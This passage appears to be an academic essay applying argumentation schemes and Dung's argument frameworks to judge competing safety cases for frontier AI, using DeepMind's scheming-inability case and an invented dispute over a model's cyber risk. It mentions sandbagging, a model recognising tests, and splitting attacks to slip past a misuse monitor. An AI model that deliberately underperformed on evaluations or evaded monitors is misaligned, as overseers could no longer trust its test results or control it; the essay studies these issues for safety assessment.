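# Argumentation schemes for weighing competing safety cases for advanced AI

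## Safety cases and the cases made against them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to aircraft, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have been trying to adapt it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI issued guidelines on safety cases in 2026. Outside reviewers who doubt a company's safety case may answer it with an opposing case, which is any structured argument against a safety case. Someone then has to decide between the two. Philosophers and computer scientists have built theories for such disputes, in which each side gives reasons that fall short of proof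 and attacks the other side's reasons.

### From the top-level claim down to the evidence

Unlike other safety paperwork, a safety case is an argument about outcomes. A company can show that it followed a design standard without showing that its product is safe, and after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that design rules did not lead developers to assess their systems as a whole. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: objectives that state what "safe enough" means, arguments for why the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope that sets the conditions under which all of this holds. Its example objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. Its example scope is a model open to anyone with a free online account,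 with an allowance for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in scaffolding (the software that users build around a model). Once improvements exceed the allowance, the developer must write a new case.

The developer normally writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then a body such as the board of directors or a regulator makes the decision. Sometimes the same body reviews the case and decides. The developer knows the system best but also gains most from a favourable decision, which invites confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues worry instead that the AI literature mostly treats a safety case as a justification produced at the point of release, whereas in older industries it grows with the system from the start of development until retirement. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical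 evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly believe that they do.

The top-level claim is the conclusion that the whole safety case is meant to establish. It is usually too broad for any single test to support, so the author breaks it into subclaims until each is specific enough for evidence to bear on it directly. Two notations are common. In Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the author draws a tree with the top-level claim at the root, links each claim to its subclaims through an argument that explains the step, and ends each branch in evidence. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has a similar structure but calls claims goals and evidence solutions. A strategy explains how the author divides a goal into subgoals, and separate boxes hold the context, assumptions and justifications. Neither notation guarantees that the reasoning is sound. *Towards a compositional semantics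 for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes the meaning of GSN diagrams as still largely informal, so two readers may accept every box in a diagram and disagree about whether the goal follows.

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply CAE to the risk that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks. They start from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and divide it into claims about conventional and novel attacks. For conventional attacks, they name specific risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technically skilled person without security training uses the model to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They then choose test tasks for each risk model, such as capture-the-flag exercises (security puzzles), and describe how evaluators should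 run them. Each step in this breakdown depends on a side-claim: that the list of risks is complete, that the test tasks represent the real activity, or that the evaluators ran the tests properly. An opponent will naturally look at these side-claims first. Feakins and colleagues also found a weakness in the diagram of the safety case, where a claim that the system poses no risk of novel attacks rests directly on evidence with no argument in between.

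### Four families of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use into four categories, which later work on AI has largely adopted.

- Inability: the system lacks the capabilities to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- Control: the system could not cause a catastrophe given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet.
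- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers whose judgement is at least as credible as that of human decision-makers report that the system is safe.

A robber and a diamond illustrate the scheme. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, is in jail, or does not steal, or because the head of the security firm says it is safe.

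Inability arguments are the simplest of these. A team of experts playing the attackers (a red team) first works out how users or the system itself could cause the harm. Because it would be reckless to test directly whether a model can build a weapon, the team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless but chosen so that failing them indicates inability to do the dangerous thing. The developer then shows that the system fails these tasks even after extra training aimed at making it succeed. Three premises matter as much as the test results: the extra training really brought out what the system can do, the system will not acquire the missing skill after release, and the red team was roughly as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues regard the last premise as difficult to justify, because no red team will think of every strategy or discover the best scaffolding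 for each task.

They also expect inability arguments to stop holding at some point. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills, so developers would have to rely on control, then trustworthiness and eventually deference. A single safety case may also combine several families of argument, so an opponent who refutes one argument has not yet refuted the case.

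### Risk cases and counter-cases

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read the safety case alongside a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Safety arguments often leave out important threats, they say, and an evaluator who reads only the developer's document may not notice the gap. Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft had raised a similar concern. A group of outside experts would write the risk case, the two sides would exchange several rounds of replies and meet in person, and the evaluators would base their decision on the strength of both documents. Clymer and colleagues compare this process to a trial in which the AI system is the defendant. Since a company can outspend its critics, they suggest that regulators fund red-teaming organisations so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

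The proposal has been influential, and the International AI Safety Report cites it. Feakins and colleagues criticize it, pointing out that the originators of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, that the UK Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it, and that Clymer and colleagues discuss it only briefly. This history is a good reason not to assume that the method has a record of success. It is a weaker objection to the newer version, in which a regulator reads a risk case beside a safety case and so loses nothing that the safety case provides. Whether the additional risk case is worth producing remains an open question.

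The best published example of an opposing case for a frontier model is an external review rather than a risk case. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In one branch of the argument, DeepMind claims that a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation. In the other, it uses proxy tasks to argue that the model lacks at least one of these. Barrett and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing the safety case from outside, as described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They began with the top-level claim and found no definition of "severe harm", so they supplied their own: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths,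 or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, by which they mean arguments that something the safety case depends on is unjustified, whether or not the system is in fact dangerous. They challenged the inference from test results to missing abilities, the reliance on human oversight, and the decision to assure the product but not the organisation that builds it. The reviewers say they worked in the spirit of trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, but in each counter-case they conclude that DeepMind's reliance on something was unjustified, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

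"Counter-case" has an older meaning that is closer to a risk case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) defined a countercase as a case for the negation of the top-level claim in *Assurance 2.0*, which proposed a more rigorous way to build and challenge safety cases. The newer meaning is more useful because it separates two kinds of opposing case that need different evidence. Experts writing a risk case about cyberattacks have to describe a believable route to harm and show that the model could take it, while those writing a counter-case may only need to show that the company's tests could not have detected the relevant skill. A counter-case can therefore succeed against a harmless model. From its success, the decision-maker learns that the company's argument is inadequate, but nothing directly about how dangerous the model is. A failed risk case does not prove that the model is safe either, since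 the experts may have missed the route that matters.

### Arguments that further information can overturn

The conclusion of a deductive argument must be true if its premises are true. A defeasible argument gives good reason for its conclusion but can be overturned by further information. Suppose the notice on a bakery door gives its opening hours as eight to six, and it is now three in the afternoon. It is reasonable to conclude that the bakery is open. If a neighbour then mentions that today is a public holiday, the conclusion loses its support, even though both premises are still true. A deductive argument would be that this bakery never opens on public holidays, today is a public holiday, and therefore the bakery is shut. Anyone who rejects the conclusion of that argument must deny one of its premises.

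Much of the reasoning in safety cases resembles the argument from the bakery's notice. Bloomfield and Rushby call a step "inductive" when the subclaims strongly support the parent claim without ensuring it, and they want authors to make each step "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". Authors can do this by stating the missing assumption as a side-claim. If the bakery argument includes the premise that nothing unusual is keeping the shop shut today, the conclusion follows strictly. The holiday then makes that premise false instead of breaking the link between the premises and the conclusion.

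Writing the assumption down as a premise helps, because a reviewer can then find it and demand evidence for it. But doubt about the inference becomes doubt about the premise. Bloomfield and Rushby regard both the premises and the conclusion of such an argument as reasonable or plausible rather than certain. A company that adds the premise "our tests bring out everything the model can do" has made its inability argument deductive, but it still has to withdraw the conclusion, as it would have without the premise, if somebody finds a better way of prompting the model.

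### How much published work exists

Two theories of defeasible argument recur in this field. Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued common patterns of argument and the questions that test them, and in 1995 Phan Minh Dung gave a mathematical account of which arguments in a set survive the attacks among them. Nobody appears to have published work applying either theory to a safety case for frontier AI, or applying ASPIC+ or Carneades, two fuller formal systems for building and evaluating arguments. Searches of the main preprint server under these names found no such work, but it may exist in journals or on websites and forums.

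*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method to part of a frontier AI cyber case. It asks the developer's team and its reviewers to build a separate argument for or against each objection, and discusses which objections a team short of time should take up first. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to an invented robotics company that wants to deploy an AI coding agent, but focuses on whether the decision-maker has understood the case. These two papers and *Lessons from External Review* all record objections carefully, but none of them uses a formal rule to compute which side's arguments survive.

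Other researchers have developed formal tools but have not applied them to frontier AI safety cases. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes software for engineering in general that uses logic programming to check safety cases and similar documents for consistency and unanswered objections. *TRACE* (2026) draws on both Walton and Dung, but to audit the commitments that AI agents make as they work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) aims to classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases and to provide reusable templates. Its aim resembles Walton's more than its method does.

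### An invented dispute

With no published specimen to analyse, a small invented one has to serve. A company wants to release a model, M, and an outside reviewer objects. The top-level claim, S, is that releasing model M under stated safeguards poses acceptable cyber risk. The two sides put forward six arguments:

- P1 (company): M failed every test of the skills needed for severe harm, so S.
- R1 (reviewer): the tests withheld tools that users would have, so failure does not show inability.
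- P2 (company): a rerun with tools gave the same result.
- R2 (reviewer): M recognised the rerun as a test, so its failures there show little.
- P3 (company): the misuse monitor blocks attack attempts, so S.
- R3 (reviewer): a predecessor caused an incident under the same monitor, so not S.

P1 is an inability argument, and P2 is an attempt to defend it. P3 is a control argument for the same conclusion, so the company could lose the whole exchange about testing and might still establish S. R1 and R2 belong in a counter-case, because the reviewer who offers them argues only that the tests do not show that M is safe and takes no position on whether it is dangerous. R3 would belong in a risk case, because its conclusion is that the risk is not acceptable.

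The reviewer's complaints about testing resemble objections raised in the DeepMind exchange. Barrett's review team objected that the safety case did not make clear what tools and accumulated context the model might have when in use, which is close to R1. They also objected that DeepMind had not proved the absence of sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance on a test. R2 is related but different, because a model may recognise a test and still do its best.

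The six arguments omit several things a real decision-maker would want to know: the proportion of attack attempts that the monitor blocks, how closely M resembles its predecessor, and how serious the incident was. They also leave open what level of risk is "acceptable". Goemans and colleagues leave that threshold open in their own template because they consider setting it a normative exercise that must take the system's benefits into account and falls outside the safety case.

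## Argument schemes and the questions that test them

In argument P1 of the invented dispute, the company infers from failed tests that releasing M poses acceptable risk. A doctor who sees nothing on an X-ray and concludes that the bone is intact reasons similarly. An argument scheme is a reusable pattern of defeasible argument, with named premises and a conclusion. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) presents sixty-five of them, nearly all collected from earlier work. A simple one is the argument from cause to effect: generally, if A occurs, B will (or might) occur; in this case A occurs; therefore, in this case, B will (or might) occur. The word "generally" allows for exceptions.

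Each scheme has its own critical questions about the ways arguments of that kind usually fail. Walton and colleagues trace this method to Arthur Hastings's 1963 doctoral thesis. Someone who accepts the premises of an argument that fits a scheme may still ask one of these questions before accepting the conclusion, and without a satisfactory answer the argument may fail. With a deductive argument, anyone who accepts the premises must also accept the conclusion. The burden of proof determines whether asking a critical question is enough to suspend an argument that fits a scheme, or whether the questioner must also bring evidence.

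Logic textbooks used to list many of these patterns as fallacies. They classed an argument from expert opinion, for example, as an appeal to authority. Walton and colleagues reply that courts could not manage without experts on ballistics or DNA, so the useful task is to tell strong instances from weak ones. This change of view also matters a great deal for inability arguments, because the pattern behind them has long been distrusted.

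### Arguing from what the tests did not find

When a company reports that its evaluators found no dangerous capability, it relies on an argument from negative evidence:

- If the model had the dangerous capability, the tests would have revealed it.
- The tests did not reveal it.
- Therefore, the model does not have the capability.

Philosophers also call this the argument from ignorance. Walton's *Arguments from Ignorance* (1995) treats it as respectable in some situations and fallacious in others. His examples include negative test results in chemistry and historians' inferences from what their sources don't mention, according to *Conceptualizing Fallacies* (2002). The usual critical questions are how far the search for evidence has gone, which side has the burden of proof, and how strong the proof needs to be.

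The strength of the argument depends mostly on the first premise. A traveller who finds no airport stop on a train's timetable can conclude that the train does not stop there, because railways list every stop. If she had only asked another passenger, who knew of no such stop, she would still have no evidence of one, but her argument would be much weaker because a passenger may not know every stop.

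Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) make the same distinction in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They define "arguing from ignorance" as supporting a claim by citing a lack of evidence that it is false, and they exempt arguments that cite a sufficiently exhaustive search for counter-evidence. Their example is a claim that engineers have found all the credible hazards because there is no evidence of others, without any mention of a search for them. The distinction is not always easy to apply. When two of the authors examined a safety case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, one marked a passage as arguing from ignorance, but both later agreed that the reasoning was sound.

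A search can be more or less exhaustive. Suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that M has a dangerous skill, and the tests never report a skill that is absent. If the tests would detect the skill nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would detect it three times out of ten, the chance falls only to about 15%. For a starting probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the probability after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). The company would report the same clean result in either case, so the report is of little use without some estimate of *d*.

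A large number of tests can give a false impression of thoroughness. In *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, Yuan and Kelly (2011) give the example of an argument that an insulin pump will not exceed the maximum permitted dose because it never did so in 400 tests. If the pump exceeded the maximum on one use in 200, 400 independent tests would still miss the fault about 13% of the time. That calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is often the weaker assumption for a language model. Repeating the same task thousands of times does nothing to support it.

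P1 is an argument from negative evidence with the first premise left unstated. To test that premise, a reviewer can divide the question of how far the search has gone into narrower ones:

1. Did the evaluators give the model the tools, prompts and time that users could give it?
2. Did the model do as well as it could?
3. Did the tests cover every skill that the harm requires?
4. Will the result still hold after release?

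The reviewer answers the first of these questions with R1, that the tests withheld tools users would have. The tests might therefore not have revealed the skill even if M has it when using those tools. The company replies with P2, that a rerun with tools gave the same result. The reviewer then questions whether M did its best, citing R2, that M recognised the rerun as a test. If both objections succeed, the reviewer who started at 20% should stay at about 20%.

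R2 needs more support than R1, since a model that recognises a test may still do its best. The reviewer would strengthen R2 by showing that M scores differently on tasks it recognises as tests than on similar tasks it does not. The company could defend the unstated premise by running the same tests on another model known to have the skill. It could also train a model to hide a skill and see whether evaluators who do not know about the training find the skill. If the tests would find no sign of the skill in any model, finding none in M is not evidence that M lacks it. The reviewer has not yet raised the third and fourth questions, which correspond to two of the premises that Clymer and colleagues attach to inability arguments.

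Even after good tests, a safety case can become an appeal to ignorance in another way, by presenting a practical rule as a factual finding. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes epistemic uses of the argument from ignorance, which draw a conclusion about what is true, from practical uses, which draw one about what people should treat as true. "The tests would have shown the skill and did not, so M lacks it" is epistemic. "Nobody has shown that M is dangerous, so we should treat it as safe" is practical, and is justified by presumptions and burdens of proof. A regulator might have good reasons to adopt such a rule or its opposite. But a company learns nothing about M by citing the rule, and it should not report the result as a finding that M lacks the skill.

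### Signs, experts, analogies, causes and comparisons

Five other schemes do much of the remaining work in AI safety cases.

| Scheme | Premises | Conclusion | Critical questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign or proxy | X is generally a sign of Y; X is present | Y is present | How strong is the correlation? Would something else account better for X? | The model fails a security puzzle, so it cannot break into real networks |
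| Expert opinion | E is an expert in the field; E asserts A | A is plausibly true | How credible is E? Is A in E's field? What exactly did E assert? Is E personally reliable? Do other experts agree? What evidence does E have? | Biologists judge that the model's answers would not help someone make a weapon |
| Analogy | Two cases are similar; A holds in the first | A holds in the second | Are they alike in the respects that matter to A? Do any differences cancel the likeness? | Supervision keeps employees from doing serious harm, so it will do the same for an AI agent |
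| Cause to effect | Generally, A leads to B; A occurs | B will (or might) occur | How reliable is the generalisation? Could something prevent B this time? | The misuse monitor blocks attack attempts, so users will not succeed in attacks |
| Comparison | Y is acceptably safe; X is no more dangerous than Y | X is acceptably safe | Is Y really safe? Do the measures cover the harms at issue? | The new model does no worse than its predecessor on misuse tests |

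*Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) illustrates the argument from sign with a falling barometer, from which people infer a coming storm. In a safety case, the sign is usually a system's failure at a proxy task, such as a puzzle that stands in for a real attack. The correlation must be strong in the right direction. Failing the puzzle indicates inability only if a system able to carry out the attack would nearly always solve the puzzle. Showing that many systems solve the puzzle but cannot carry out the attack does not help the company making the case, because its argument depends on what failure indicates, not success.

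The six questions about expert opinion come from Walton, and Yuan and Kelly quote them as a model for their own work. The question about personal reliability is awkward when the experts work for the developer. The question about evidence is often the most productive. The safety case for the Swiss waste store left a panel of experts to choose which uncertainties to study, and Greenwell and colleagues objected that it should have listed some of the scenarios the panel excluded, with the reasons. A company that relies on a red team could similarly list the routes to harm the team considered and dropped. In a deference argument the expert is itself an AI system, so asking whether it is reliable amounts to asking for a separate safety case.

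Analogies help most when there is little direct evidence. In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a new diagnostic tool that shares its architecture and data checks with one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is also safe. Lee and Zhu's team warn that such analogies weaken as the systems diverge in architecture or context. An AI agent and a supervised employee, which DeepMind's safety case also compares, differ far more than two versions of a medical tool. Opponents use analogies too. R3's conclusion that the risk from M is unacceptable is based on a predecessor's incident under the same monitor, so the company may fairly ask how closely M resembles the predecessor.

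P3 fits the scheme from cause to effect, and the obvious question for a reviewer is what could prevent the monitor from working, such as a user who splits an attack into innocent-looking requests. But one causal link can support different inferences. Macagno, Walton and Reed (2017), in *Argumentation Schemes. History, Classifications, and Computational Applications*, use Aristotle's example that fever causes fast breathing. One can infer fast breathing from fever, and the absence of fever from normal breathing, but inferring fever from fast breathing is a guess at an explanation. Developers who investigate a fault also reason from effect to cause. In an example from Lee and colleagues, engineers consider three explanations for a system that keeps crashing and change how it manages memory. When the crashes stop, they conclude that memory leaks were the cause. When a developer claims to have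 fixed a model's misbehaviour, a reviewer should ask whether the fix removed the cause or only the behaviour that the tests can detect.

Arguments from comparison can easily claim too much. In another example from Lee and colleagues, the argument is that a new model is safe and acceptable because it does as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. That conclusion needs the premise that ChatGPT and Gemini are acceptably safe, and Lee and colleagues point out that many baseline systems lack formal certification. Without that premise, the comparison supports only the claim that the new model is no worse than the others on those benchmarks. A company might still treat the existence of equally risky rivals as a reason to release, but that is an argument about values and consequences that the benchmarks do not settle.

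### Schemes and fallacies in safety engineering

Yuan and Kelly brought schemes into safety engineering because the existing notations helped engineers write safety arguments but did little to help anyone challenge them. They proposed ten schemes based on the literature of their field. The most general is the argument from hazard avoidance, in which a developer argues that a system is acceptably safe because they have addressed all identified hazards. Its critical questions are whether the list of hazards is complete, whether it describes each hazard accurately, and whether the controls are adequate. Yuan and Kelly illustrate the danger of an incomplete list with a Lufthansa Airbus that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in 1993. A safety feature delayed the brakes for about nine seconds because it required both wheels on the ground, and crosswinds had tilted the aircraft onto one wheel.

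Yuan and Kelly apply their argument from historical data to the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006, when leaking fuel caught fire and fourteen people died. The safety case had classed a fuel leak as "Improbable" on the basis of past service records. Yuan and Kelly match each critical question to a criticism in Haddon-Cave's inquiry: the records might have missed minor leaks, maintenance staff thought leaks were far more common, and the aircraft had since been modified for refuelling in flight. The last criticism corresponds to the question of whether anything has changed since the data were gathered. That question is especially relevant to AI models, because developers retrain them and connect them to new tools after testing.

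Yuan and Kelly suggest that the accident might not have happened if someone had asked these questions. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because they took the criticisms from an inquiry held after the accident. It shows that the questions can organize known objections. To find out whether they also lead reviewers to new objections, someone would have to give safety cases with known faults to two groups of reviewers, only one of which has the questions, and compare the results. Greenwell and colleagues planned trials of this kind for their own catalogue of fallacies.

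To build that catalogue, Greenwell and colleagues found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-experts could follow. Two of the researchers read them separately and then agreed on a list of errors: 29 in a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft, 2 in the case for the waste store, and 14 in a preliminary case for the whole of European airspace. In the first case, four premises supported a claim that the training for flight crews was valid, but only one of them concerned validity. The team then combined these findings with five general lists of fallacies to produce a catalogue of 33 fallacies in eight groups.

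The two reviewers' totals imply that they overlapped on only 8 of the 45 errors. Part of the difference arose because one reviewer stopped marking an error that kept recurring, and the study was not designed to measure agreement. The authors nevertheless called the disparity significant. On these figures, a company that hires one reviewer to look for bad reasoning should expect to miss much of what a second would find.

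Schemes can prevent some of these errors at the writing stage. Both reviewers criticised the airspace case for concluding that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when one controller hands an aircraft to another. Greenwell and colleagues call this fallacious composition. Yuan and Kelly's scheme for arguing from the parts of a system to the whole includes a premise that the parts do not interact hazardously. An author who uses the scheme has to fill in that premise, and a reviewer can then ask for the evidence.

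Greenwell and colleagues left fallacies of refutation out of the catalogue, reasoning that refutations seldom appear in safety cases. They also left out misrepresenting an opponent's argument, because they assumed that nobody was trying to deceive. These omissions matter more when there are two opposing cases than when there is one, because an opposing case consists largely of refutations. Anyone who judges both sides would need a longer list, since critics can attack a weak example and ignore the main argument, or answer a claim that the company never made.

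Later work continued in both directions. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) turns to software because manual review requires expensive expertise. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters, safety engineers' term for specific recorded doubts about a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

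### A taxonomy for AI systems

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and used them to classify the parts of an AI safety case. They divide claims into three types: that a system is safe outright or relative to another, that it is safe within stated limits, or that it is safe because its capabilities are limited. They name ten forms of argument and pair each with a dominant kind of reasoning: deductive, inductive, abductive (inference to an explanation), statistical or analogical. They recognise seven families of evidence, including tests, expert judgement, formal proofs and records from real use.

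Their purpose is to help a developer choose and assemble the parts of a safety case, whereas Walton's critical questions help the other side test one. But they also supply criteria for judging evidence. Tests, for example, should be representative and reproducible and should cover the contexts in which people will use the system. A reviewer could also use these criteria to reach R1, the complaint that the tests were not representative.

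This taxonomy has no separate category for negative evidence. An inability argument falls under what Lee and colleagues call an intrinsic argument, which their summary pairs with deductive reasoning. Yet one of their examples is that training makes the model refuse forbidden requests "across tested scenarios". To extend that claim to all scenarios, the developer has to generalise from the tests, and both R1 and R2 attack that generalisation. Lee and colleagues say elsewhere that arguments about capability combine deductive and empirical reasoning, but a developer who relied only on the summary might present a series of clean test results as a proof.

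A similar problem affects arguments from compliance. In one of their examples, a system follows the company's safety framework, and no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. It strictly follows that the system poses no unacceptable risks, but only because the second premise assumes almost everything in dispute. Yuan and Kelly treat an argument from a standard development process as defeasible, and ask whether the process suits the situation, whether the developers had enough experience, and whether they were short of time or money. A reviewer can investigate those questions more easily than the claim that no compliant system poses unacceptable risks.

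### Incomplete lists and disputed labels

Nobody has shown that any list of schemes is complete. Walton and colleagues count over a dozen schemes in one earlier list, almost thirty in another and over fifty in a third, and say that none "can claim exhaustivity". The length of their own list depends on how one classifies the subtypes. They put it at sixty-five, while *Argument Schemes and Argument Mining* gives ninety-six. Yuan and Kelly likewise say that many more safety schemes are possible. The list of questions attached to a scheme may also be incomplete.

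A safety case might therefore pass every standard question and still be wrong. Inferring that a case has no faults because asking the standard questions revealed none is an argument from negative evidence, and it is only as strong as the chance that the questions would have exposed a fault. An incomplete list matters much less to a reviewer who is looking for faults. If a critical question leads the reviewer to discover that tools were withheld from the model during testing, that finding holds even if the list omits other questions. The lists are therefore better suited to writing an opposing case than to certifying a safety case.

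Critics have also asked what justifies the schemes. Lumer (2022), in *An Epistemological Appraisal of Walton's Argument Schemes*, describes Walton's method as abstracting patterns from groups of similar arguments, and judges the results partly by whether they help people to reach and communicate justified opinions. People often argue badly, so the popularity of a pattern cannot show that it is a good one. Macagno and colleagues cite a practical defence by Walton and Giovanni Sartor that schemes let people reach a provisional conclusion when gathering more evidence would take time and money, and that they serve people's goals better than the alternatives. This defence is convincing for a traveller reading a timetable, but less so for a company that could postpone a release and run more tests, unless the delay would itself do serious harm.

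Reviewers may also disagree about which scheme an argument follows. Macagno and colleagues mention real texts that seem to fit two schemes at once, students who confuse one type of argument with another, and the complaint that there are too many schemes to use conveniently. P1 is both an argument from negative evidence, because no dangerous skill appeared, and an argument from sign, because failure on the tests is supposed to indicate inability. Reviewers who classify it differently would still raise the same two objections, R1 and R2. On the first reading, these are reasons to doubt that the tests would have revealed the skill, and on the second, they are other explanations for the failure.

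The choice of scheme makes more difference for R3. If R3 is an argument from analogy, the company will ask how closely M resembles its predecessor. If it is an argument from historical data, the company will also ask whether the record of the incident is reliable and whether anyone has modified the monitor since. A reviewer could try to avoid the questions about the record and the monitor by insisting that R3 is an analogy, just as a company could present an argument from tests as an argument from compliance. The sensible rule is to let each side ask the questions for any scheme that plausibly fits. This takes longer, but the two sides do not have to agree on a label. Labels would matter much more if the procedure gave each scheme a fixed weight or burden of proof, because two reviewers could then classify the same words differently and reach opposite verdicts.

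## Attacks between arguments and how a verdict is computed

A reviewer can use critical questions to raise objections, and a company will usually have answers. Someone reading an exchange such as the invented dispute about M then has to work out which arguments survive. In theories of defeasible argument, an analyst first records which arguments attack which, then applies a rule to select the ones that survive.

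### Three kinds of attack

A rebutting attack is an argument for the opposite conclusion. An undercutting attack is an argument that the premises do not support the conclusion in this instance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits this distinction to the philosopher John Pollock, whose *Justification and Defeat* describes a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. His usual example of an undercutting defeater is an object that looks red under red lights. The lighting removes the reason for thinking that the object is red, but it gives no reason to think that it isn't, since red things also look red in red light.

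An undermining attack is an argument that a premise is false. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, a tutorial, gives an example of both undermining and undercutting. Someone believes that John was in London one morning because he was in Holland Park, which is in London. Jan says he met John in Amsterdam at about the same time, which undermines the premise that John was in the park. John then turns out to be a suspect in a robbery in the park, and Jan turns out to be his friend. This undercuts the inference from Jan's testimony, because a friend has a reason to lie, but it does not show that John was in the park.

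In the invented dispute, R3 and P1 rebut each other, as do R3 and P3, because the conclusion of R3 is that the risk is unacceptable and the conclusion of P1 and P3 is that it is acceptable. The exchange about testing consists entirely of undercutting attacks. In R1, the reviewer accepts that M failed the tests but argues that the failures do not show that M lacks the ability, because tools were withheld. In P2, the company accepts that tools were missing but argues that adding them in a rerun made no difference. In R2, the reviewer accepts the result of the rerun but argues that it shows little. Neither side has yet undermined a premise, which the reviewer would do by producing logs showing that the tools in the rerun did not work.

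Rebutting attacks usually run in both directions and undercutting attacks in only one. P3 and R3 are each a reason to reject the other. But P1 is not a reason to reject R1, because M's failure on the tests is not evidence that the tests were good.

### Dung's framework

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, defines a framework as a set of arguments and a relation recording which of them attack which, and ignores everything else about the arguments. An argument graph shows this with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. The graph of the invented dispute has seven arrows: R1 attacks P1, P2 attacks R1, R2 attacks P2, R3 and P3 attack each other, and R3 and P1 attack each other.

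Dung then defines several kinds of set:

- A set is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred* set is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- The *grounded* set is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.

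The set {P1, P2} is conflict-free but not admissible, because R2 attacks P2 and neither member attacks R2. The set {R2} is admissible because nothing attacks R2, and {R1, R2} is admissible because R2 defends R1 against P2. Anyone who holds an admissible set can answer every attack on it using only arguments in the set. Dung proves that every framework has at least one preferred set, and some have several. Every framework has exactly one grounded set, which may be empty.

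### Working out the grounded set

*A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* (Caminada, 2008) gives a procedure that can be carried out by hand. The procedure labels each argument "in" (accept it), "out" (reject it) or "undecided".

1. Label an argument "in" if all its attackers are out. An argument with no attackers qualifies immediately.
2. Label an argument "out" if at least one of its attackers is in.
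3. Repeat both steps until a pass adds no new labels.
4. Label everything that remains "undecided".

| Pass | Newly in | Newly out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R2 | P2 |
| 2 | R1 | P1 |
| 3 | none | none |

R2 has no attackers, so it is in, and P2 is therefore out. P2 was the only attacker of R1, so R1 is in and P1 is out. P3 and R3 can each be in only if the other is out, so the procedure stops there and both remain undecided. The grounded set is {R1, R2}. The reviewer has won the dispute about testing, but the top-level claim S is undecided because the company's argument for it, P3, and the reviewer's argument against it, R3, are both undecided.

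The two preferred sets are {R1, R2, R3} and {R1, R2, P3}. A consistent person could defend either one, holding with the first that the risk from M is unacceptable or with the second that it is acceptable. P1 is in neither set because only P2 could defend it against R1, and no argument counters R2. Dung illustrates the same kind of standoff with Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. That case also has two preferred sets, and its grounded set is empty.

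Caminada also recasts the two tests as rules for a debate. To show that an argument is in the grounded set, its defender must answer every line of attack without repeating an argument, although the opponent may repeat. To show that it is in at least one preferred set, the defender must still answer every line of attack, but only the defender may repeat arguments. Suppose the company defends P3 and the reviewer replies with R3. Under the grounded rules, the company cannot repeat P3, so it must use its only other attack on R3, which is P1. The reviewer replies with R1, and the company then plays P2 and loses to R2. Under the preferred rules, the company repeats P3, the reviewer has no new argument against it, and the company wins. The reviewer would get the same two results by defending R3. Membership of one preferred set is therefore weak support for a release, since it shows only that the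 company can maintain its position without contradicting itself.

### What happens when the reviewer withdraws R2

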